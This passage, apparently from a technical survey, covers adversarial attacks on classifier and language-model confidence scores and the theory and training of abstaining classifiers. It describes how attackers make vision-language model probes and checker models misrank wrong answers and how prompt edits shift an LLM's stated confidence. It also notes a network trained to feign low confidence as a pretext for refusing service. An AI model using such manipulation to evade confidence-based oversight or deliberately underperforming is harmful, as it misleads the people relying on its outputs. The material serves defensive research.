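EfficientNetB0's accuracy stayed at 77.67% throughout, but the white-box attack made its ranking of answers by confidence close to the worst possible. Almost all of the 20% of answers in which it was most confident were wrong, so a user who responded by raising the confidence threshold would have kept mainly errors.

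The black-box attack roughly tripled the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for four networks, but their confidence scores still ranked predictions better than random. ResNet50 fared much worse, probably because the stand-in networks used to craft the attack had the same design. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, all five networks ranked predictions worse than random.

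In the white-box setting, even a perturbation limit of 0.0005 raised EfficientNetB0's AURC to 291.5. This result may overstate the practical danger, because ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004. If an attacker had to submit such a file, rounding would erase changes this small.

### Ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

Averaging several networks helped against very small changes. Under a white-box attack limited to changes of 0.0005, the AURC rose to 269.0 for a single ResNet50, 154.8 for an ensemble of five and 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. At a limit of 0.005, most of this advantage disappeared, and the AURC for the ensemble of ten rose to 510.5.

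Monte Carlo dropout gave little protection when the attacker knew the weights. Galil and El-Yaniv used the variance over ten runs as the confidence score for MobileNetV2. Attacking the variance directly raised the AURC from about 120 to 453.2. Attacking the softmax score with dropout switched off raised it to 624.3, even though the system still ranked its answers by variance.

SelectiveNet, which has a separate head for deciding when to answer, showed the same pattern. At 77.8% coverage, a version with a VGG16 body trained on CIFAR-10 had a selective risk of 0.67% without an attack, 7.72% when the attack targeted the selection head, and 8.29% when it targeted the softmax score instead.

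These risks look modest only because the network misclassified few images, about 646 of the 10,000 in the test set. At 77.8% coverage, SelectiveNet accepted about 52 of these errors before the attack, 601 after the direct attack and 645 after the indirect one. Training a selection head did not help much, since under the same limit the AURC rose to 122.5 for SelectiveNet and 133.8 for an ordinary VGG16 with a softmax threshold.

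Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that the indirect route works better because the softmax score gives the attacker a more direct way to control an image's distance from the decision boundary. SelectiveNet's two heads also share a body, so a change that moves an image towards the boundary probably affects the selection head as well. The difference appeared only with larger changes. At a limit of 0.0005, both routes gave a selective risk of 1.63% with the VGG16 body.

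Ordinary attacks, which aim only at the label, had already made other measures of uncertainty unreliable. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. On perturbed inputs, the models' uncertainty did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Does adversarial training help?

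Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked a version of EfficientNetB0 trained on adversarial examples. At a white-box limit of 0.0005, its AURC rose to 144.7, about half the ordinary version's 291.5. At 0.005, it reached 569.9, slightly worse than the ordinary version. They concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. They suspected that it prepares a network for the larger changes that push images across the decision boundary, and suggested training on ACE's perturbations or on smaller ones.

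A result from one network is weak evidence, and this network was trained with a method that uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Ledda and colleagues tested 23 networks trained specifically to resist attack. For each image, they searched for the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker could produce in the network's outputs. They call the difference the uncertainty span. A span of zero would mean that the attacker cannot change the score.

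On CIFAR-10, where entropy can range from 0 to 2.30, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 networks. Ledda and colleagues considered the result for the remaining network unreliable because its design can defeat gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet, where the maximum entropy is 6.91, the average span was between 1.35 and 2.27. The attacks took 150 steps, with perturbation limits of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on ImageNet, so they were stronger than ACE's single step of 0.005.

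Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the resistance. Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of one of them is z. Ordinary training leads an ideal network to output z. Adversarial training leads it to output

z − β(2z − 1)

where β is the amount by which the attacker can shift the output. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network outputs 0.74. Ledda and colleagues argue that such a network starts out less confident, so an attacker has to do more to reach any given high confidence.

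This argument carries over only partly to selective classifiers. If a network's scores are all lower, its users will also set a lower threshold, and an attacker only needs to change the order of the scores. The narrow span of the scores is more relevant, but Ledda and colleagues did not measure how well the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones. Their closest test mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from classes the networks had never seen, and altered only the unfamiliar ones. In five of six networks, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from about 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. In the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35. Adversarial training therefore seems to weaken these attacks without stopping them.

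### Attackers who do not know the right answers

An attacker using ACE must know which answers are wrong in order to raise their confidence scores. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks, but note that another accurate model could supply the labels. Some attackers may not need the true labels. For example, someone trying to harm a lender could raise the confidence of every loan approval and lower that of every refusal.

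*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), from the same group as Ledda and colleagues, distinguishes overconfidence attacks from underconfidence attacks, neither of which requires labels. In the example of the ten digits, raising every score above 0.90 would get all ten answers accepted, for a selective risk of 30%. Lowering every score below 0.90 would send all ten digits to the clerk. In a hospital, an underconfidence attack could cause many unnecessary tests.

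An attacker without the labels can also use the model's own confidence to guess which answers are right. These guesses are more accurate when the score separates right answers from wrong ones well. If the attacker lowers the scores of the five digits that scored above 0.90 and raises the other five above them, the five highest-ranked answers include all three errors. Selective risk at 50% coverage is then 60%, the same as when the attacker knew the labels.

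The owner of a model could also misuse abstention. Rabanser shows that a network can be trained to give artificially low confidence on chosen inputs while its accuracy stays high, which would give an institution an excuse to refuse service. The proposed defence combines a cryptographic check with a calibration audit. The audit helps because the network's accuracy on those inputs is far higher than its confidence.

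### Vision-language models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive later test, in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. The attack altered each image in many small steps, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They saved each altered image in ordinary 8-bit form and checked that the model still gave the same answer, character for character.

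They used three sets of questions, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each model and set. They tested seven confidence scores, including the probability of the words in the answer and probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 on unaltered images. It fell to 0.09 or less when the attacker knew which answers were right.

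Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used two of the seven scores to test an attacker who had to guess from the model's original confidence which predictions were correct. The AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still worse than random, but guessing removed much of the attack's effect.

They then simulated a selective system with a threshold that let through 10% of the wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one combination of model and question set, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, although accepting every answer would have given 50%. After they adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong, an attack aimed directly at the system made it less accurate in all 12 combinations than accepting every answer would have been.

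Retraining the probes on attacked images made them harder to manipulate but less informative. For one model, the best AUROC under attack rose from 0.061 to 0.385, while the AUROC on unaltered images fell from 0.865 to 0.629. Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained only the probes, so retraining the whole model might work better.

Using a separate model to check the first model's answers helped only while the attacker had no access to the checker. The checker's average AUROC was 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.57 on images altered to fool the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's score, and to 0.29 when the attacker also knew the checker's weights.

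The attack's changes did not transfer well between models, so the attacker needs the weights of the model that answers. Strong JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the score by between a quarter and two thirds. With long answers, the probes for two of the four models stayed above 0.5 under attack, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain why. They did not test confidence scores computed by comparing several sampled answers.

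### Confidence stated in words

Many language models are available only through a service that hides their internal scores. Users can still ask the model to state its confidence, for example "80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower this number with small changes to the prompt, such as typos and synonyms, or by adding words chosen to reduce it.

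One method that replaced, swapped or removed words lowered the stated confidence on about 43% of questions, with an average drop over all questions of 7.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding words lowered average confidence by up to 29.5 points in one setting with Llama-3-8B, but the average drop with GPT-3.5 was only 1.6 points. In a smaller test on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the average drops were 4 to 7 points. These models are now old, so the exact drops may not apply to current ones.

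Unlike ACE, these attacks often changed the answer as well. The word-changing method altered about 42% of originally correct answers. Common defences, such as paraphrasing the prompt, were mostly ineffective and also changed the stated confidence on harmless prompts.

Stated confidence can also be difficult to attack because it hardly changes when information is missing, but this makes it not very useful for deciding when to abstain. When Obadinma and Zhu removed most of the words from a question, the average stated confidence changed by less than 15%, although the answers changed much more often.

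Internal scores can still help against attacks that don't target them. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studied attackers who intercept and alter a prompt so that a language model answers falsely. The models were more uncertain when the attack succeeded than when it failed, and a detector could use this difference to flag successful attacks. An attacker who also targeted the uncertainty might get past such a detector.

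Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks that lower confidence. In a system that abstains below a confidence threshold, these attacks mainly cause needless rejections. Raising the confidence of wrong answers would be more dangerous, but Obadinma and Zhu expected less room to do so because the models already output high confidence for most answers.

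## What abstention can guarantee against an attacker: theorems of 2020 to 2022

The attacks described so far defeated particular confidence scores and detectors, so a better abstention rule might still stop them. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proved theorems about what any abstention rule could achieve. One compares a classifier that may abstain with one that must always answer, when an attacker can change each input by at most ε.

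### Robust error with detection

The comparison needs a measure of error that suits both kinds of classifier. If rejections cost nothing, a system that rejects every input would look perfect. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, therefore counts a rejection as an error if the input is unaltered, but not if an attacker has altered it. The robust error with detection is

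E[ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, abstain} } ]

Here f(x) is the output of the whole system, either a label or "abstain", and 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. An input x counts as an error if the system rejects or mislabels x itself, or if it accepts and mislabels some altered version within ε of x.

Suppose a system labels 92 of 100 clean images correctly, rejects five and mislabels three. For 30 of the 92, an attacker can find a version within ε that the system accepts and mislabels. The robust error with detection is 5 + 3 + 30 = 38%. For a classifier that always answers, the same formula gives the ordinary robust error, the share of inputs with at least one mislabelled version within ε.

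### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr uses the term "detector" for a selective classifier meant to reject altered inputs. The main theorem, first circulated in 2021, is that any detector with robust error β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that always answers and has robust error at most β at distance ε/2.

The new classifier handles an input x̂, which may be altered, as follows:

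1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it labels it correctly, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x is one such input and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different accepted input x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore right on x̂ in both cases.

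Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, and the receiver gets 011. If at most one bit is wrong, the sender must have transmitted 111. If two bits may be wrong, the sender could have transmitted either 000 or 111, and the receiver knows only that there was an error. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one.

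The earlier example with 1,000 weak features also shows the factor of two. Lowering every feature of a typical B by slightly more than 0.1 makes a classifier that always answers mislabel it. A detector could in principle keep rejecting the altered input until the shift approaches 0.2, at which point the input looks like a typical A.

### The converse and its cost

Tramèr also proved a converse. A classifier with robust error β at distance ε/2 yields a detector with robust error at most β at distance ε. The detector accepts an input x̂ only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of x̂.

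Suppose this detector accepts an altered image x̂ that is within ε of the clean image x, and gives it a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x at distance ε/2. The argument needs a halfway point, which always exists for the L-infinity and L2 distances but may not exist if the distance is the number of changed pixels.

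The converse construction lowers accuracy on clean images. The detector labels a clean image correctly only if the classifier labels every image in its neighbourhood correctly, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attack, the top CIFAR-10 entry correctly labels 93.7% of clean images and 73.7% of images under attack at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. A detector built from it would be robust to attacks at distances up to 16/255, but it would reject some clean images that the classifier labels correctly, amounting to about 20% of all clean images.

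Together, the two theorems imply that the option to reject at most doubles the size of the changes that a system can withstand at a given robust error. Limits on robust classifiers therefore carry over to detectors. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% under attack. A detector with 99% clean accuracy has the same limit of 19% when the attacker's changes can be twice as large. (Tramèr's text has half as large here, which appears to be a slip.)

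Neither construction limits how much computation the classifier can use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to four brightness steps in either direction, the neighbourhood contains about 10²⁹³¹ images. Tramèr considers an exact search of such a neighbourhood intractable for deep networks, so the first theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier.

### Fourteen published detectors

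Tramèr proposed using the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would have been sceptical of a claim of 90%. The theorem shows that a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 can be turned into a classifier with 90% at 4/255, though not necessarily a computationally efficient one. A claim to have built such a detector might still have attracted less suspicion.

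The survey covered 14 published detectors. Where researchers had reported separate error rates, Tramèr added the share of clean images the detector rejected, the share of altered images it missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the sum was 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The sum can count the same image twice, so the robust accuracy implied by the original claims may have been higher.

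The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The next table lists eight of the claims and compares them with current classifiers. The CIFAR-10 figures for L-infinity come from RobustBench, and the others from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which analyses the same leaderboard.

| Data and distance | Detector's ε | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2, 2021 | Best listed classifier at ε/2 now |
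|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% | 87% or less |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% | 87% or less |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 4/255 | 96% | 85% | below 96% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% | 74% or more |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% | 74% or less |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 26/255 | 80% | 44% | 74% or less |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 2/255 | 68% | 55% | 62% or more |
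| ImageNet, L-infinity | 10/255 | 76% | 30% | 62% or less |

The last column contains limits because the leaderboard tests only one size of change for each data set and distance: 0.5 for L2, 8/255 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the attacker's limit grows, so a model with 74% at 8/255 has at most 74% at 10/255. The limit in the third row follows from clean accuracy, since no CIFAR-10 model on the L-infinity list labels even 96% of unaltered images correctly.

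Five of the eight claims still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard. Classifiers may now match the 68% claim on ImageNet. The leaderboard does not test L2 changes as large as 1.45, so we cannot use it to check the 75% claim. The 66% claim was plausible from the start, but it could still be false.

The last row is from Hendrycks and Gimpel's separate paper on adversarial images. Like most of the 14, it was published without a test against a strong adaptive attack. Many of the researchers had shown that they could detect some fixed attacks and concluded that they could detect all attacks. One detector for handwritten digits was reported to have 74% robust accuracy against L2 changes of up to 8.9. A change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually replace a 4 with a real 9.

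Certified defences give a cleaner comparison because their robust accuracy comes with a proof that no change within the limit can succeed. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results are close to what the theorems predict, but they are weaker evidence than they look because a large gap would not have been surprising either. Unlimited computation would certainly help certification, since one could check every image in the neighbourhood.

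### Could slow classifiers really be better?

The survey shows that if the detectors were as good as their inventors claimed, then very robust classifiers are possible, though they would be too slow to run. Perhaps such classifiers are possible and the claims were true.

Tramèr knows of no proof against this but gives several reasons to doubt it. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that for one artificial task with Gaussian data, a robust classifier needs more training data than an ordinary one, no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the networks had enough capacity to fit those images but failed on new ones. The slow classifier in the theorem also uses its extra computation only after training, to query a finished detector about nearby images, so it learns nothing more about what cats and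 dogs look like.

The leaderboard fits this explanation fairly well. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% for a network published in 2018 to 74% for one published in 2024, which trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. But the 2024 network is also much larger, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from data and how much from computation.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed artificial tasks in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. The tasks are also generative, meaning that an input can have many valid answers, whereas an image classifier has to find a single right label. The result therefore makes the objection more credible in general but does not support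 any of the 14 detectors. Later attacks broke a number of them, as one would expect from the theorem.

### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

In Tramèr's theorem, the detector is fixed before the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues had already studied a learner that receives a batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer. For example, a website might check all of a day's uploaded images at night.

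The learner trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows the examples, the classifier and the algorithm then takes a batch of n ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as they like with anything, with no limit ε on the size of the change. The learner sees the altered batch and chooses which inputs to reject. It should make few errors on the batch and reject few of the inputs that the attacker left alone.

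Having a batch of inputs helps the learner against an attacker who sends one misclassified image many times, because the learner can detect that unusually many inputs fall in a region where the training data do not determine the label.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts by accepting everything and then repeats three steps:

1. Among the classifiers that agree with h on all the training examples, it finds the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that are still accepted.
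2. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, it rejects every input on which the two differ.
3. Otherwise, it stops.

In this algorithm, ε is the tolerated error rate, not the size of a change.

The parcel machine from the noise-free theory shows how Rejectron differs from El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, which abstains wherever any two consistent hypotheses disagree. The training examples put the surcharge limit above 4 kg and at most 7 kg. Suppose h uses 5.5 kg. In a batch of 100 parcels, three weigh between 5.5 and 7 kg and none weigh between 4 and 5.5 kg. With a tolerance of 5%, Rejectron answers for all 100, because it can make at most three errors. If an attacker replaces 40 of the other parcels with 6 kg ones, a limit of 7 kg disagrees with h on 43 parcels, and Rejectron rejects all 43.

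The learner can find the strongest disagreement using only an ordinary training routine that minimises errors. It builds an artificial training set in which each real example appears n + 1 times with the label from h, and each accepted test input appears once with the opposite label. This repetition prevents the routine from changing the label of any real example to fit more of the test inputs. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

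The proof of the error guarantee is short and makes the same noise-free assumptions as El-Yaniv and Wiener's. The true rule f\* agrees with h on all the training examples, so it is one of the candidates in step 1. If the accepted inputs that h got wrong made up more than a share ε of the batch, f\* would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Rejectron rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example. If a rule accepts all n training examples and is not too complex, it will probably accept nearly all unaltered test inputs, because they come from the same distribution.

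With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the batch and the share of the original inputs that the rule would reject are both at most

√( (2d/n) log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

where d is the VC dimension of the class. For a single limit on a line, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 5.4%. For a class with d = 100, it is 54% with 10,000 examples and about 6.5% with a million.

To halve its error rate, Rejectron needs about four times as many examples, compared with roughly twice as many for an ordinary classifier on ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this in general. The guarantee is weaker still under noise. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, errors and needless rejections can add up to a constant times √η, or 0.1 times that constant when η is 1%.

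The guarantee does not limit how many altered inputs the learner rejects. If an attacker alters 30% of the inputs in a batch, the learner may reject all of those, plus the few ordinary inputs that the bound allows. An attacker can therefore still overload the people who review rejected inputs, even without causing many errors.

They tested the idea on handwritten letters, using a variant called URejectron that chooses what to reject without the training labels. In one test, the attacker repeated misclassified letters many times. In another, the test set included capitals, although the training set had only lower-case letters. URejectron rejected mostly the repeated letters and the capitals, and was accurate on the rest.

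### Large changes in random directions

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) found a setting in which abstention helps by much more than a factor of two. The attacker changes a network's features, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes from an image. A tiny change in the pixels can move these features a long way, so they assume the attacker can move the features any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random subspace.

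A classifier that always answers must fail for at least one class. It divides a huge ball around all the ordinary data among the classes, and at least one class gets no more than half of the ball. If an attacker starts from an image of that class and moves its features far enough in a random direction, they land in another class's region with a probability of nearly one half or more. Changing the boundary to protect this class exposes another class to the same attack.

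A classifier that can abstain does not have to divide up the empty space. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule that gives an input the label of the closest training example if it is within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. The attacker then succeeds only if the random direction passes within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, there are m training examples, and the attacker can move in n₃ of the n₂ feature dimensions, the chance of this is at most

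m × ( cτ / (r √(1 − n₃/n₂)) )^(n₂ − n₃)

where c is a constant, and the theorem requires τ to be small compared with r √(1 − n₃/n₂). With 50,000 training examples, 100 dimensions and one random direction, and leaving out the constant, the formula gives about 10⁻²⁵ if τ is half of r. A smaller τ makes the rule safer, but it also makes the rule reject more clean inputs that are far from all training examples.

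This model favours the defender much more than one that allows attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, in which the attacker chooses the direction. Balcan and colleagues suggest that their model may better fit changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, because these can alter the features a lot but leave the attacker few options.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must classify each input as it arrives rather than wait for a whole batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a stream in which ordinary inputs arrive at random and an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner must answer or abstain on each input before it sees the next, and then learns the true label. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was ordinary.

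This can work for the parcel machine if the distribution of ordinary weights is known. For each parcel in the disputed interval, the machine chooses the label that, if right, would leave more of the ordinary parcels in dispute. If that label is wrong, the disputed share falls by at least half. After 20 mistakes, the interval contains fewer than one in a million ordinary parcels, so the machine can abstain on everything inside it and still label nearly all ordinary parcels. If the machine could not abstain, an attacker could keep choosing weights in the shrinking interval and cause mistakes indefinitely.

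Goel and colleagues proved that, for a general class with VC dimension d, the number of mistakes over T inputs grows at most in proportion to d² log T. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved this bound to d log T. For d = 10 and a million inputs, its learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

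The learner performs worse if it does not know the distribution of ordinary inputs. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' argument for this case. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off when the attacker must choose the inserted inputs in advance. For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner can keep mistakes to about T^α and needless abstentions to about d × T^(1−α). With α = ½, d = 1 and T = one million inputs, both are on the order of 1,000.

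All these sequential results assume that some rule in the class labels every input correctly. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops this assumption for language models that answer questions. An adversary chooses the questions, and the system learns only whether each answer it gave was right, as from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The system adjusts its confidence threshold as it goes, so that over T questions the number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. This limits selective risk but not abstention, so a system with a poor confidence score may have to abstain on most questions.

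### Why the results do not conflict

Tramèr's theorem limits the benefit of abstention to a factor of two in perturbation size, while Goldwasser and colleagues allow changes of any size, partly because they define errors differently. For Tramèr, an altered image keeps the label of the original. If changes could be of any size, a safe detector would then have to reject even genuine 9s, in case they were altered 4s. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each prediction against the correct label of the input the learner receives.

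The other reason is that Rejectron chooses what to reject after the attack. Tramèr's proof applies one fixed detector to the clean image, the altered image and a third image nearby. Rejectron can produce a different selection function for each batch, so its decisions on one batch do not determine its decisions on another.

The result of Balcan and colleagues avoids the factor of two in another way. Tramèr's classifier searches every point where the attacker might have started. In the random-direction model, only the attacker knows the direction, so the classifier cannot search back along the line to find the original features.

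None of these guarantees yet covers a deep network that labels photographs. The VC dimension of such a network can exceed its number of training images, and Rejectron's bound is then above 100%. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the method of Goldwasser and colleagues performed poorly with deep networks under a strong attack designed for learners that see the test batch.

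Palumbo and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They kept a limit on the size of the changes, let the learner see the test batch, and used Tramèr's rule of rejecting any input too close to the classifier's decision boundary. If some classifier in the class withstands every change of up to 2ε, a learner that sees the batch but rejects nothing has a guarantee against changes of up to ε, and adding rejection raises this to 3ε. However, their learner may fail to find a classifier that meets the conditions of the proof, and then there is no guarantee.

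A practical version of their method reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at distance 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite. Tramèr's theorem does not strictly apply to a learner with access to the batch, but the result would be plausible by the theorem's standard, since an ordinary classifier had already reached 79% at half that distance.

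## Training classifiers to reject perturbed inputs, 2019 to 2026

The theorems bound how much abstention can help, but they do not show how to build a network that rejects perturbed images. Most attempts to build one start from adversarial training, which is still the most effective way to make an ordinary classifier resist small changes to its input.

Adversarial training is a contest between an attacker and a trainer. If w stands for the network's weights, L for the cross-entropy loss and δ for a change to the image x, the goal is

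min over w of E[ max over changes δ within ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

For each training image, the attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change within ε that raises the loss most. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images, which is the outer minimization. Researchers can't compute the exact inner maximum for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small steps like the one in the fast gradient sign method, and after each step it moves the image back within ε of the original if it has gone outside.

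This procedure rewards confidence everywhere within ε. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on the worst altered image, the loss is 0.51, and raising that probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01. It also moves the decision boundary away from the training images. Ledda and colleagues point out that uncertainty is highest near the boundary, so moving it away should make it harder for an attacker to get good images rejected.

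Training does not specify how a classifier should behave on perturbations larger than ε. Stutz and colleagues found that errors often begin just beyond this limit and that the network makes them with high confidence. They trained a digit classifier against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 and let it reject low-confidence inputs. Its robust error was 1.7% for changes of up to 0.3 and 100% for changes of up to 0.4.

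### Targets that fade with distance

During adversarial training, one method gives the network an extra output for abstaining. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained a classifier together with the region of inputs on which it should abstain. They observed that earlier work on detecting adversarial images had not explained how detection affects the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They compared their method only with detectors that had been tested against attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier.

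Stutz and colleagues kept the ordinary outputs and changed what the network should predict for altered images. In their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the target probabilities for an image with K classes are

target = λ × (all probability on the true class) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for each class)

λ = (1 − size of the change / ε)¹⁰

For an unaltered image, λ is 1 and the network should be certain. At the full distance ε, λ is 0 and the network should give every class the same probability, which is 0.1 for ten classes.

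| Size of the change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The hope is that a network with low confidence at distance ε will also have low confidence farther out, including under types of perturbation not used in training. For an arbitrary image, equal class probabilities are a more sensible prediction than near certainty about one class.

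Stutz and colleagues also change the attack used in training. The attack in ordinary adversarial training lowers the probability of the true class, but an image with a low score for every class would just be rejected. Their attack instead searches for the perturbation that gives the highest score to any wrong class. Half of each batch is unaltered images, so the network still learns to classify those with high confidence.

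Fading targets also help when two classes lie close together. Suppose there are only two inputs, exactly ε apart and with different labels, and 20% of the data are at the first. Adversarial training moves copies of each input onto the other. At the first input, the wrong label then appears four times as often as the right one, so the network learns the wrong label there and misclassifies 20% of clean data. With fading targets, copies moved the full distance favour neither label, and the network classifies both inputs correctly, although its confidence at the first input is only 60%.

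After training, the system rejects inputs with a low softmax response. For every method they compared, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold as they did for the ordinary network, so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They chose it without using altered images, so it is not tuned to a particular attack.

The next table gives the robust error on CIFAR-10, in percent, after each network rejects its low-confidence inputs. The comparable network had ordinary adversarial training on the same mixture of clean and altered images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image. L1 distance is the sum of the pixel changes.

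| Attack | Adversarial training | Fading targets | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7 | 68.4 | 43.5 |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 81.0 |
| L2, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 70.9 |
| L1, 24 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 96.9 |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 74.4 | 23.0 | 36.9 |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 78.7 | 66.1 | 72.1 |

Training with fading targets did slightly worse than adversarial training on the attack used to train both networks, and much better on most other attacks. TRADES did best on the training attack, but its network had about ten times as many weights. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, fading targets had a lower robust error even on the training attack, at 39.1% compared with 56.0% for adversarial training. When the attack started from random noise, the CIFAR-10 network trained with fading targets accepted none of the images, while the adversarially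 trained one accepted 75%.

The method also avoids most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes on unperturbed images. Among accepted unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 6.7% for this method, 15.5% for adversarial training and 7.4% for an ordinary network.

Stutz and colleagues ran 84 separate searches for errors on each SVHN network. For the adversarially trained network, the best single search produced a robust error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all the searches combined. For the network with fading targets, the best search produced only 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all of them. They took this larger gap as evidence that the network with fading targets is harder to attack. But if each new search keeps finding new errors, there are probably others that all 84 missed.

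### A stronger attack

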